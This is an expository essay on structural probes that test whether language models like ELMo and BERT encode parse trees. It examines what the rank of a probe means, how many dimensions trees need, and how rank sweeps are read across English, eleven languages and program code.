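# Rank and Capacity of the Syntactic Subspaces Found by Structural Probes

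## Parse trees, word vectors and the structural probe

A structural probe tests whether a neural language model represents the grammar of the sentences it processes. The probe is a single linear map that researchers train on sentences with known parse trees. It succeeds to the extent that distances between the mapped word vectors match distances in the tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* and tested it on the language models ELMo and BERT. The probe recovered roughly four fifths of the links in the parse trees using only a low-rank map, and Hewitt and Manning concluded that these models embed whole parse trees in a low-rank space. How far that conclusion holds depends on what the rank of the map measures and how much the probe itself learns in training.

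### Trees as distances

A dependency tree represents a sentence's syntax as links between pairs of words. In each link, the head is the central organizing word and the dependent is a kind of modifier. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give three conditions for such a tree: one word, the root, has no head; every other word has exactly one head; and a unique path leads from the root to each word.

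Take one of their example sentences, *We took the morning flight*. The root is *took*. Its subject *We* and its object *flight* depend on it directly, while *the* and *morning* depend on *flight*. That makes four links, or edges, for five words. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them:

| | We | took | the | morning | flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **We** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
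| **took** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **the** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **morning** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **flight** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Joining every pair of words at distance 1 in this table rebuilds the tree, but the table doesn't show which end of each edge is the head. We can tell from each word's depth, its number of edges from the root, because the head is always the shallower end. Here *took* has depth 0, *We* and *flight* have depth 1, and *the* and *morning* have depth 2.

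Tree distance often differs from distance in the sentence. *Took* and *the* are adjacent but two edges apart in the tree, whereas *took* and *flight* have two words between them but share an edge. This difference matters for meaning in longer sentences. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the Stanford NLP Group's companion essay to the 2019 paper, uses the example *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. The words *the store was out of food* appear consecutively, but the chef is the one who has no food. That fact would help a model predict what comes next, since the chef is more likely to go shopping than the store is to close its kitchen. This is a reason to suspect that language models learn syntax without being given parse trees.

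### Word vectors and probes

Neural networks represent words as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word type (an item in the vocabulary) one fixed vector, so *store* had the same vector in every sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which gives each word token (one occurrence of a word in a text) a vector that depends on the entire sentence. ELMo uses a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that process the sentence word by word, one from left to right and the other from right to left. Both are trained to predict the next word in their own direction.

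Such models work in layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token. ELMo has three layers. Layer 0 builds each word's vector from its characters alone, and layers 1 and 2 add context. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) is a transformer, an architecture in which every layer draws on the words to the left and right at once. It also learned from unlabeled text. The vectors have 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version, and 1,024 in BERT-large and ELMo.

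Those numbers are unlabeled, so researchers train a second, usually much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a property from the vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines probes formally. The original model *f* turns an input *x* into vectors *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps those vectors to a property *z*, such as each word's part of speech. The probe learns from its own annotated data while the original model stays frozen, so whatever *g* finds in the vectors was there before the probe's training began.

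Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and the probe's training data as well as on the model, and that a property the probe can predict from the vectors may play no part in the model's own predictions. According to the Stanford NLP Group essay, a probe can show only whether the model encodes a property in a form that this particular probe can extract.

Most early probes attached a label to a word or to a sentence. A parse tree is harder to probe for because it relates all the words of a sentence, and a probe powerful enough to build a tree might have learned to parse on its own. Hewitt and Manning therefore asked only whether a single linear map turns distances between word vectors into tree distances for every sentence.

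### How the structural probe works

Let a sentence have word vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, all from the same layer and each with $m$ numbers. The probe is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $m$ columns. For two words $i$ and $j$ it predicts the distance

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 .$$

The probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the difference by $B$ to get $k$ numbers, and adds up their squares. It uses the same matrix for every pair of words in every sentence, so a good fit reflects a property of the vector space as a whole.

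To find $B$, Hewitt and Manning minimize the gap between predicted and true distances over a corpus of parsed sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \, \right| .$$

Here $d_{T_\ell}$ is the tree distance in sentence $\ell$ and $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in it. The loss is an L1 loss, a sum of absolute differences. If the probe predicts a distance of 2.4 between *We* and *morning* and their tree distance is 3, the pair adds 0.6 to the sum. Dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences from dominating the loss, since a 40-word sentence has 1,600 ordered pairs (counting each word with itself) and a five-word sentence has 25. Training uses gradient descent for at most 40 passes over the data, and the learning rate drops to a tenth of its value whenever the loss on held-out development sentences fails to reach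 a new minimum. BERT splits some words into pieces, and the probe uses the average of the pieces' vectors for those words.

Hewitt and Manning matched tree distances to squared vector distances because this worked consistently better than using plain ones, and they left the reason for later work. A squared distance is not a proper distance, since it can violate the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point may be shorter than the direct route). This has little effect on the scores, because taking square roots after training repairs the inequality without changing the order of the distances, and the predicted tree depends only on that order.

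The probe's tree is the minimum spanning tree of its predicted distances, meaning the *n* − 1 links that connect all *n* words with the smallest total distance. Joining only the pairs at distance exactly 1 would link almost nothing, because real predictions are values like 0.8 or 1.3. With perfect predictions, the minimum spanning tree would be the true tree, because true edges have length 1 and every other pair is at least 2 apart.

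The edges of a spanning tree have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning train a separate depth probe to supply it. This probe has its own matrix, trained so that the squared length $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$ of each mapped vector approximates the word's depth. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root, and the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the two probes to produce a rooted, directed tree, which can be compared using the usual parser metric. Work on rank and capacity mostly concerns the distance probe.

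### Two ways to keep score

The main metric is UUAS, the undirected unlabeled attachment score. It is the share of true tree edges that the predicted tree contains, ignoring punctuation. For example, a parser that links each word of *We took the morning flight* to the next gets *We–took* and *morning–flight* right and the other two links wrong, for a UUAS of 50 percent.

The second metric, distance correlation, uses all the distances, not just the shortest. For each word, it takes the Spearman correlation between the true and predicted distances to the other words, which measures how well the two orderings agree. Hewitt and Manning average these correlations over sentences of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

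The choice of metric can decide a comparison. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser that had an identical lightweight parameterization. The parser scored higher on UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the trend reversed under a second, less common metric. UUAS also hides variation between relations, because it pools all edges and so gives common relations the most weight. Links that attach prepositions, the objects of prepositions, determiners like *the*, and nouns that modify other nouns together make up about 41 percent of the usual English test set, as calculated from the edge counts in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026). A probe could therefore do badly on whole clauses and still score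 well.

### The first results

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-parsed English. Vigneaux and colleagues count about 800,000 edges in the training sections of the standard split and about 47,000 in the test section. The trees follow Stanford Dependencies, a scheme that derives dependency edges from the treebank's phrase-structure trees by rule. Jurafsky and Martin note that such conversions never produce crossing edges, so the resulting trees are wrong for sentences that need them.

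$B$ was square for the main results, so that it could have full rank and use every dimension of the vectors. The last column below gives the share of sentences in which the depth probe finds the root.

| Source of the distances and depths | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
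| Weighted average of layer 0 vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained BiLSTM over layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The top four rows are baselines. Each isolates something that could produce a decent score without any learned syntax.

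The chain is the lazy parser from above, and it gets almost half of all English edges right. Any vectors that encode word positions should match it, so a UUAS around 50 is not evidence of syntax. The trained models score 28 to 34 points higher than the chain.

From ELMo's context-free layer (layer 0), the probe scores 26.8 on whole trees, far below the chain, which shows that it cannot build trees from vocabulary alone. Part of the reason is mechanical. If *the* occurs twice in a sentence, both tokens have the same layer 0 vector, so no choice of $B$ can separate them or attach them to different nouns. The low score is therefore weaker evidence about whether the probe learns facts about particular words when it can. The depth results suggest that it does. From the same vectors, the depth probe finds the root in 54.3 percent of sentences, presumably because some words, especially verbs, are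 much more likely to be roots than others.

The third baseline gives each word an average of all the layer 0 vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from the word. It scores 51.7, barely above the chain, so simply averaging neighbouring words cannot explain the high scores.

An untrained BiLSTM is the most demanding of the four baselines. It has the dimensions of ELMo's layer 1 but random weights, so it mixes context into the vectors without having learned anything about language. The probe still reaches 59.8 on it, though Hewitt and Manning found that the trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. This agrees with a broader finding, reviewed by Belinkov, that random networks preserve a lot of information a probe can decode, so scores for trained networks should be compared with scores for random ones. By this measure, training on text accounts for 17.2 of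 ELMo's 77.0 points. The table has no untrained transformer, so BERT-large's lead of 22.7 points over the random BiLSTM combines the effects of training and a different architecture.

Researchers have since applied the structural probe to newer models than the ones it was first used on. Vigneaux and colleagues apply it to BERT-base, which they call an "older, smaller model", and to newer and larger models, up to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a probe of the same design at every layer of the language models it studies. Both papers fix $k$ at 64 instead of using a square $B$.

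That number bears on the first question about the 2019 scores, which is how much of the vector space the map needs. A square $B$ can use all 1,024 directions, but Hewitt and Manning also trained maps with fewer rows and found that accuracy stopped rising well short of full width. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) calls the space spanned by the rows of $B$ the "syntactic subspace". The name implies that a small $k$ reflects a property of the model, but it might instead reflect a property of trees or of how the probe was trained.

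The other question is how much of the score comes from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Manning deliberately chose a linear map, and granted that a deep network would almost certainly parse better. But a square $B$ for ELMo or BERT-large still has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, over a million trainable parameters, and it learns from vectors that encode each word's identity as well as its context. The baselines show that such a probe cannot recover parse trees from just any vectors, but they do not measure how much it memorizes about words from its training sentences. Control tasks measure this by using random answers, which a probe can learn only by memorizing.

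## What the rank of a probe means and how many dimensions a tree needs

For BERT-large, the matrix $B$ turns a word's vector of 1,024 numbers into $k$ numbers, one per row. The rank of $B$ is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. A matrix with the rows (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2) has rank 1, because its second output is always twice its first, so all its outputs fall on a single line when plotted. The rank is the number of dimensions over which the mapped words can spread, and it is at most $k$.

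A low-rank matrix discards information. The vectors it sends to zero make up its null space, which for the small matrix above includes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). If two words' vectors differ by a vector in the null space, the probe predicts a distance of zero between them. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge in a footnote that their distance is therefore a pseudometric, a measure that can be zero for two different points. A matrix with 64 rows and 1,024 columns has a null space of at least 960 dimensions. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the syntactic subspace.

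Those 960 dimensions may still encode syntax. If a model recorded the same grammatical fact along two separate directions, a probe could use one and ignore the other without losing accuracy. A successful low-rank probe shows that a few dimensions are enough to recover the tree, but it doesn't show what the rest contain.

The cap $k$ also differs from the number of dimensions a trained probe uses. Training can stretch the vectors much more along some directions than others, but it rarely shrinks a direction to exactly zero, so counting the dimensions in use requires a threshold. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split the map into a rotation and one scaling weight per dimension. With a cap of 1,024, only 189 of the weights for tree distance stayed above 0.0001. Hewitt and Manning use "effective rank" for a third quantity, the smallest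 cap that lets the probe recover syntax without losing accuracy, which they put at 64 or 128.

### How much the probe can adjust

Written out in full, the squared distance is

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=(h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j)=(h_i-h_j)^\top A\,(h_i-h_j), \qquad A=B^\top B .$$

The predictions depend on $B$ only through $A$. If we rotate or reflect the mapped space with a matrix $Q$ satisfying $Q^\top Q=I$, then $(QB)^\top(QB)=B^\top Q^\top QB=B^\top B$, so $A$ and all the distances stay the same. A lemma in *On Geometric Connections of Embedded and Quotient Geometries* (2021) gives the converse for full-rank matrices with the same number of rows, which produce the same $A$ only if one is a rotation or reflection of the other.

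A single row of $B$ therefore can't be interpreted by itself. Two training runs could produce matrices with no row in common and still predict identical distances. The distances can determine only the subspace and how much the probe stretches each direction within it.

This freedom also affects the parameter count. *Restricted Riemannian geometry for positive semidefinite matrices* (2021) gives the number of free parameters in a matrix like $A$, with $m$ columns and rank $k$, as $mk-k(k-1)/2$. The subtracted term is the number of independent rotations in $k$ dimensions. For BERT-large, simple arithmetic gives:

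| Maximum rank $k$ | Entries in $B$ | Rotations | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65,536 | 2,016 | 63,520 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 523,776 | 524,800 |

Cutting a square probe matrix to 64 rows removes fifteen sixteenths of its entries but reduces the number of free parameters only by a factor of about eight, because each row adds fewer free parameters than the one before. The first row adds 1,024, the 64th adds 961 and the last adds one. A 64-row probe is low-rank, but it is not a small model, since it still has more than 63,000 free parameters.

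### Exact distances need one dimension per edge

How many dimensions does a tree need if the squared distances are to match the tree distances perfectly? Take three words joined in a chain, *a–b–c*, and let $u$ be the step from *a* to *b* and $v$ the step from *b* to *c*. Each step has length 1. The squared distance from *a* to *c* is

$$\lVert u+v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,u\cdot v=2+2\,u\cdot v .$$

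The tree distance is 2, so $u\cdot v$ must be zero and the two edges must meet at a right angle. The same is true of edges that do not touch. Any two edges of a tree lie on a common path. Call them *p–q* and *r–s*, with $t$ edges between *q* and *r*, and write $D$ for squared distance. Then

$$(q-p)\cdot(s-r)=\tfrac12\left(D_{ps}+D_{qr}-D_{pr}-D_{qs}\right)=\tfrac12\left((t+2)+t-(t+1)-(t+1)\right)=0 .$$

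Every edge is perpendicular to every other. A sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ edges, and $n-1$ mutually perpendicular directions take up $n-1$ dimensions.

The published form of this result comes from Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They prove that any tree with $n$ nodes fits exactly into $n-1$ dimensions, and they call the arrangement a Pythagorean embedding. To build it, place the root at the origin, then place each word one unit from its head in a direction that no other edge uses. For *We took the morning flight*, this gives:

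| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| **took** | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| **We** | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| **flight** | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| **the** | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| **morning** | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

*We* and *the* differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, which is their tree distance. Coenen and colleagues also note that any two exact embeddings of the same tree have the same shape, so every exact embedding of that tree needs the same number of dimensions.

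A probe with 64 rows can thus fit tree distances exactly only for sentences of at most 65 words, counting punctuation marks, which the treebank's trees also include. Distance correlation is computed on sentences of 5 to 50 words, which need 4 to 49 dimensions for an exact fit. These limits follow from the theorem alone and don't describe what BERT does.

The same geometry explains why squared distances suit trees, a question that Hewitt and Manning had left open. With plain distances, a branching tree cannot fit exactly, however many dimensions are used. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from the others. The first and second dependents must then lie on a straight line through the verb, on opposite sides of it. The same holds for the first and third, so the second and third land on the same point, although they should be at distance 2. Coenen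 and colleagues show more generally that squaring is the lowest power that works for every tree, since for any power below 2 a word with enough dependents makes an exact fit impossible.

### Approximate trees from random directions

A trained probe never reproduces tree distances exactly, and allowing small errors considerably reduces the number of dimensions a tree needs. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues use this to define a random branch embedding, which places each word at its head's position plus a random step of length about 1, without forcing the steps to be perpendicular. A network could build such a layout using only local information, by moving each word towards its head's position plus a vector specific to that word.

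The errors shrink as the number of dimensions, $d$, grows. For two words at tree distance $m$, the squared distance averages $m$, with a standard deviation of $m\sqrt{2/d}$. (The theorem in the paper gives a different spread, $\sqrt{m/2k}$, without defining $k$. The formula here follows from the variance of a chi-square variable.) In 64 dimensions the standard deviation is about 18 percent of the tree distance, so the squared distance is 1 ± 0.18 for words one edge apart and 2 ± 0.35 for words two edges apart. In 1,024 dimensions the standard deviation is about 4 percent.

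With random steps, 65 words is no longer a hard limit, and the method doesn't suddenly fail at any other length. The tree of an 80-word sentence has 79 edges and can't fit exactly in 64 dimensions, but the random embedding represents it with the same relative error as any other sentence. The number of dimensions needed then depends on how much error we tolerate.

Coenen and colleagues compared these ideal layouts with BERT-large. They took the vectors from layer 16, applied a structural probe with all 1,024 dimensions available, and projected the result onto a plane. The pictures resemble both the exact embedding and the random branch version, and differ from a layout in which every word has a random position. This is weak evidence because a flat picture leaves out most of the space. They also measured the edges, whose average squared length ranges from about 1.2 for verb particles and adverbial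 clauses to about 2.5 for fixed multi-word expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as *was* in *was sold*. In an exact embedding, every edge would have a squared length of 1. BERT's trees are therefore bent and unevenly stretched even when the probe has far more dimensions than any sentence requires.

### Correct edges need far fewer

UUAS asks only for the right edges, and a tree can have all of them with badly wrong distances. Consider a chain of four words and a map of rank 1 that places them at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line:

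| Pairs | Tree distance | Squared distance on the line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two pairs one word apart | 2 | 4 | 2 each |
| The two ends | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The minimum spanning tree joins the neighbours, so UUAS is 100 percent. Distance correlation is also perfect, because the order of the distances is right. But the errors in the loss add up to 10, the same as if $B$ were all zeros and predicted 0 for every pair, since the six tree distances also sum to 10. Shrinking the gaps from 1 to about 0.71 reduces the total error to 3, the lowest possible for evenly spaced points on a line. Three dimensions would reduce it to zero. Minimising the loss therefore favours using dimensions that improve neither score.

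One dimension isn't always enough to recover a tree's edges. Monma and Suri (1992) point out in *Transitions in Geometric Minimum Spanning Trees* that the minimum spanning tree of points on a line is always a path from left to right. Each word on a path has at most two links, so a line can recover at most two of the three edges between a verb and its three dependents. In a plane, we can place the dependents around the verb at 120 degrees to one another, each at squared distance 1 from the verb and 3 from the other dependents. The squared distance between dependents should be 2 to match the tree, but the verb is still every dependent's nearest neighbour, so the minimum spanning tree is correct.

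How far can a plane go? If two neighbours of a word lie less than 60 degrees apart, they are closer to each other than the farther one is to the word, and the spanning tree drops an edge. So there is room for five links around a word, and for six only when all six have equal lengths and equal angles. Monma and Suri prove that this is the only obstacle. Any tree in which no node has more than five links is the minimum spanning tree of some set of points in the plane. In dimensions, the two standards compare as follows (the figures for particular trees are worked out from the arguments above):

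| Tree | Exact distances | Correct edges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of four words | 3 | 1 |
| Verb with three dependents | 3 | 2 |
| *We took the morning flight* | 4 | 2 |
| 40-word sentence, no word with more than five links | 39 | 2 at most |

*We took the morning flight* belongs with the verb and its three dependents because *flight* has three links, to *took*, *the* and *morning*.

A third dimension helps for words with six or more links. Robins and Salowe, in *On the Maximum Degree of Minimum Spanning Trees*, show that the largest number of links a point can have in such a tree equals the Hadwiger number of the space's unit ball. This is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping, which is 2 on a line, 6 in a plane and 12 in three dimensions.

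A two-row probe is still not a practical parser. In Monma and Suri's construction, the edges shrink drastically at every level of the tree, and the grid needed to draw it has sides that grow like 2 to the power of the height squared. For a tree of height 5, that is 2 to the 25th power, or about 34 million. They conjecture that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Word vectors are far too noisy to encode such fine distinctions, and the training loss pushes every edge towards length 1. But the theorem does show that if a probe needs 64 dimensions to reach its UUAS, the shape of parse trees alone can't explain that number.

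Results on real models also suggest that a probe can recover long edges and miss short ones. Vigneaux and colleagues find that a probe of BERT-base recovers multi-word expressions and passive auxiliaries among the best and adverbial clauses worst. In the measurements on BERT-large, the first two have some of the longest edges and adverbial clauses have some of the shortest. The comparison is loose, because the models and ranks differ, but this pattern is geometrically possible. A spanning tree keeps a long edge if every other way of connecting the word is longer, and it loses a short one if some wrong neighbour is even closer.

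### One map for every sentence

So far we have embedded each tree in its own space. A structural probe uses the same $B$ for every sentence, which has two opposite effects.

Sentences can share dimensions. The probe never compares words from different sentences, so their trees can overlap in the mapped space without affecting the fit, and the same 25 dimensions can serve every sentence of 26 words. Sharing also makes small training sets easy to fit, whatever the vectors encode. If the 25 edge vectors of one sentence are linearly independent in BERT's space, some linear map sends them to 25 perpendicular unit steps, even if we draw the tree at random. Forty such sentences have 1,000 edges in total. If all 1,000 edge vectors are independent, which a space of 1,024 dimensions allows, a single map of rank 25 fits all forty trees perfectly.

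A perfect low-rank fit to a handful of sentences is therefore no evidence of syntax. A probe can fit arbitrary trees this way only up to 1,024 edges, because no more than 1,024 vectors can be linearly independent in that space. The training sections of the Penn Treebank have almost 800 times as many edges. Past the first thousand or so, an exact fit is possible only if the model's vectors are arranged in a way that suits the trees.

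The second effect raises the required rank. Suppose a model always marks one kind of link with a step $a$, another with $b$ and a third with $c$. One three-word sentence uses $a$ and $b$, another uses $b$ and $c$, and a third uses $a$ and $c$. Each sentence alone needs two dimensions. The map has to make the two steps in each sentence perpendicular, so all three steps must be perpendicular, and the sentences together need three dimensions. With more kinds of step in varied combinations, the number of dimensions needed can be well above the number of words in any one sentence. The required rank then depends on how the model arranges its vectors as well as on the trees.

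The rank at which a probe stops improving thus depends on whether the score measures edges or distances, how long the sentences are, and how much of the layout the model reuses from one sentence to the next. A rank of 64 for UUAS would be a different finding from a rank of 64 for distance correlation.

The closeness of 64 to the length of a long sentence explains nothing by itself. The $n-1$ rule applies to exact distances, which BERT does not have, and UUAS could in principle be perfect with far fewer dimensions. Other quantities are also about the right size. Vigneaux and colleagues count 42 dependency relations in the training and development data, and one could equally explain the number as a dimension or so for each relation. Later papers set $k$ to 64 by convention, because Hewitt and Manning did, so they add no new evidence for the number.

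Training and testing a probe only on sentences of up to 20 words could distinguish between the explanations. If sentence length sets the rank, the probe should stop improving at about 19 dimensions. If it still improved up to 64, the cause would have to be the model's layout or the probe's training.

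## How parse accuracy changes as the rank grows

In a rank sweep, researchers train the same structural probe at several maximum ranks $k$ and compare the scores. The claim that syntax takes up only a small part of a model's vectors rests mainly on where these scores stop improving. That point depends on the model, but also on how finely the sweep samples $k$, how much the scores vary by chance, and what counts as an improvement.

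### Running and reading a sweep

Researchers usually double the rank $k$ at each step. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried every power of two from 8 to 512 on models of program code. Doubling covers a wide range with a few training runs, but it locates the smallest sufficient rank only roughly. If the score stops rising at 64, that rank could be anywhere from 33 to 64.

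A rank sweep also requires choosing a layer. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado picked each model's best layer using probes with 128 dimensions, then varied the dimension on that layer alone. The best layer at 128 dimensions may not be the best at 16, so this procedure slightly favours ranks near 128. It is safer to choose both the layer and the rank on development sentences and keep the test set for the final score, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

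Training starts from random numbers, so two runs at the same rank give slightly different probes. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* reports three runs for each of 121 pairings of a training language with a test language. UUAS varied by more than 2 points between runs in only eight pairings, all with different training and test languages. Variation of a point or so hardly matters at low ranks, where accuracy rises steeply, but it can hide the start of a plateau. The test set adds further uncertainty. For a UUAS of 80 percent on 47,000 edges, roughly the size of the Penn Treebank test section, the standard error is about 0.2 points even if we treat every edge as independent.

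The sweep also needs a rule for where the plateau begins. Here is an invented example, with three runs at each rank on a model with 768 dimensions:

| $k$ | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean UUAS (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| 16 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| 32 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| 64 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| 128 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
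| 256 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| 768 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Mean parse accuracy is highest at rank 256. The smallest rank with a run that falls within the range of the three runs at 256 is 128. The smallest rank with a mean within one point of the best is 64, and the smallest that reaches 95 percent of the best mean is 32. The 95 percent rule is too generous, because a left-to-right chain already scores about 49 without any syntax. Requiring 95 percent of the gain over the chain raises the threshold from 76.2 to 78.6, and the smallest rank that meets it is 64. All of these rules are defensible, but the ranks they select differ by up to a factor of four.

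The best achievable training loss never gets worse as $k$ grows, provided the probe's rows can be set to zero, which some designs prevent. For example, a probe with 64 rows can reproduce any 32-row probe by setting its other 32 rows to zero. If a score falls at high rank, the good low-rank map is therefore still available, but training either failed to find it or found another map that fits the training sentences better.

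### The 2019 curve

Hewitt and Manning varied the probe's rank $k$ for ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large. Parsing accuracy stopped improving once $k$ reached 64 or 128, and all three models seemed to need about the same rank. They published the curves as a graph, without a table of values or a rule for where the plateau starts, so "64 or 128" is an estimate read from the graph and is uncertain by a factor of two. That range is 6 to 13 percent of the dimensions in ELMo and BERT-large, which have 1,024, and 8 to 17 percent in BERT-base, which has 768.

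Hewitt and Manning varied the rank $k$ because a network stores many kinds of information and so probably doesn't use its whole space for parse trees. They take a larger $k$ to mean both a more expressive probe and a larger share of the model's capacity devoted to syntax. These are different quantities, and the sweep changes both at once.

The plateau shows that some projection onto 64 to 128 dimensions keeps everything a linear probe of this kind needs to reach its best UUAS. The tree therefore can't be spread so evenly over all the directions that dropping most of them must reduce accuracy. The discarded directions may still contain more syntax, as the previous section explained.

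The plateau has also been shown only for edges, so we would need a separate curve for distance correlation to know whether the rest of the geometry levels off at the same rank.

The agreement between the three models is harder to interpret. ELMo and BERT have different architectures and learned from different text, so if the plateau reflected how each model arranges its vectors, we might expect it to occur at different ranks. A shared plateau fits better with something the experiments had in common, such as the treebank, the loss or the optimizer. But models trained to predict words may also converge on similar arrangements, and a coarse sweep could easily miss a difference between 40 and 60 dimensions. Running the same sweep on an untrained network would help separate these explanations. If its curve flattened at the same $k$, though at a lower score, learned syntax would not be needed to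 explain where the plateau occurs.

### Eleven languages in one model

Multilingual BERT is a version of BERT-base trained on text in 104 languages. Chi, Hewitt and Manning trained structural probes of various ranks on it, using treebanks for eleven of those languages, and plotted UUAS at layer 7 for some of them. They again found no gains beyond about 64 or 128 of the 768 dimensions. The trees follow Universal Dependencies rather than the Stanford Dependencies used in 2019, so the plateau does not depend on that annotation scheme or on the *Wall Street Journal*.

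Chi, Hewitt and Manning also include an untrained transformer baseline, which the 2019 table lacked. They gave the attention layers random weights but left the word-piece and position vectors unchanged. For English, the probe scores 57.4 on this baseline and 80.1 on the trained model.

They then asked whether the languages share a subspace, by testing probes on languages they had not trained on:

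| Training data for the probe | Mean UUAS, 11 languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8 | 80.1 | 66.3 |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| The ten other languages | 70.4 | 68.9 | 51.3 |
| The best single other language | 68.5 | 65.4 | 51.1 |
| None (the better of two baselines) | 54.9 | 57.4 | 44.2 |

The baselines are the untrained model and the left-to-right chain. A probe trained without any parsed sentences in the test language still beats the better baseline by about 16 points on average, which means that much of the information it uses must be common to several languages. The gain is smallest for Chinese, at 7 points. The scores in the "best single" row are somewhat inflated because Chi, Hewitt and Manning chose the source language for each test language after seeing the results.

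The probes also transfer between languages with different word order. In French, some adjectives come before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages where the adjective almost always comes first recovered 86 percent of French adjectives that follow their noun and 84 percent of those that precede it.

To compare the subspaces directly, Chi, Hewitt and Manning measured the average principal angle between them, which is 0 degrees for identical subspaces and 90 degrees for perpendicular ones. The angles range from about 54 degrees (Spanish and French) to 62 (Czech and Chinese). Pairs with smaller angles tend to transfer better (rank correlation of 0.78 for UUAS).

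Those angles are surprisingly large for a shared subspace. If the probes had 128 rows, as in the paper's comparison of layers, the principal angles between two random subspaces of the same size would average about 69 degrees, by a standard calculation. The measured subspaces are closer than that, though far from identical. The angles are probably large partly because they give equal weight to every direction, whether the probe stretches it strongly or shrinks it almost to nothing. Two probes could therefore agree on the important directions while differing on dozens of unimportant ones. This would also explain how transfer can work so well at such angles, and it suggests that fewer directions matter than the probe has rows.

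The joint probe for eleven languages is 2.7 points worse on average than separate probes, possibly because eleven languages together need a higher rank than one. More rows might close the gap if each language adds its own directions, but they wouldn't help if the languages use the same directions in conflicting ways. A rank sweep of the joint probe could distinguish these cases.

### Program code

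Programs also have parse trees, called abstract syntax trees, with tokens at the leaves and labelled nodes such as *assignment* or *block* above them. The structural probe was designed for dependency trees, whose nodes are all words, so it can't be applied to code unchanged.

The AST-Probe of Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado converts each tree into a binary one, then records the height of the lowest node that covers each pair of neighbouring tokens. The order of these heights is enough to rebuild the tree. For example, if the gaps between four tokens *a b c d* have heights 2, 1 and 3, splitting at the largest separates *d* from the rest, and splitting at the next largest separates *a* from *b c*. The probe learns a projection under which squared distances between neighbouring tokens have the same order as the heights. It also learns a vector for each label to name the nodes.

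Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado trained probes on 20,000 code snippets in each of Python, JavaScript and Go, and tested five language models with 768 dimensions. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds. A node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token are correct. On Python, the best model reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.37 for a network with random weights.

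The best dimension for the AST-Probe was between 64 and 128 for every model and every programming language. This matches the results on English, although the tasks are quite different. The AST-Probe has to order the distances between neighbours and predict labels, whereas the structural probe has to fit the distances between all pairs of words. The geometry of trees gives no reason to expect these tasks to need the same number of dimensions.

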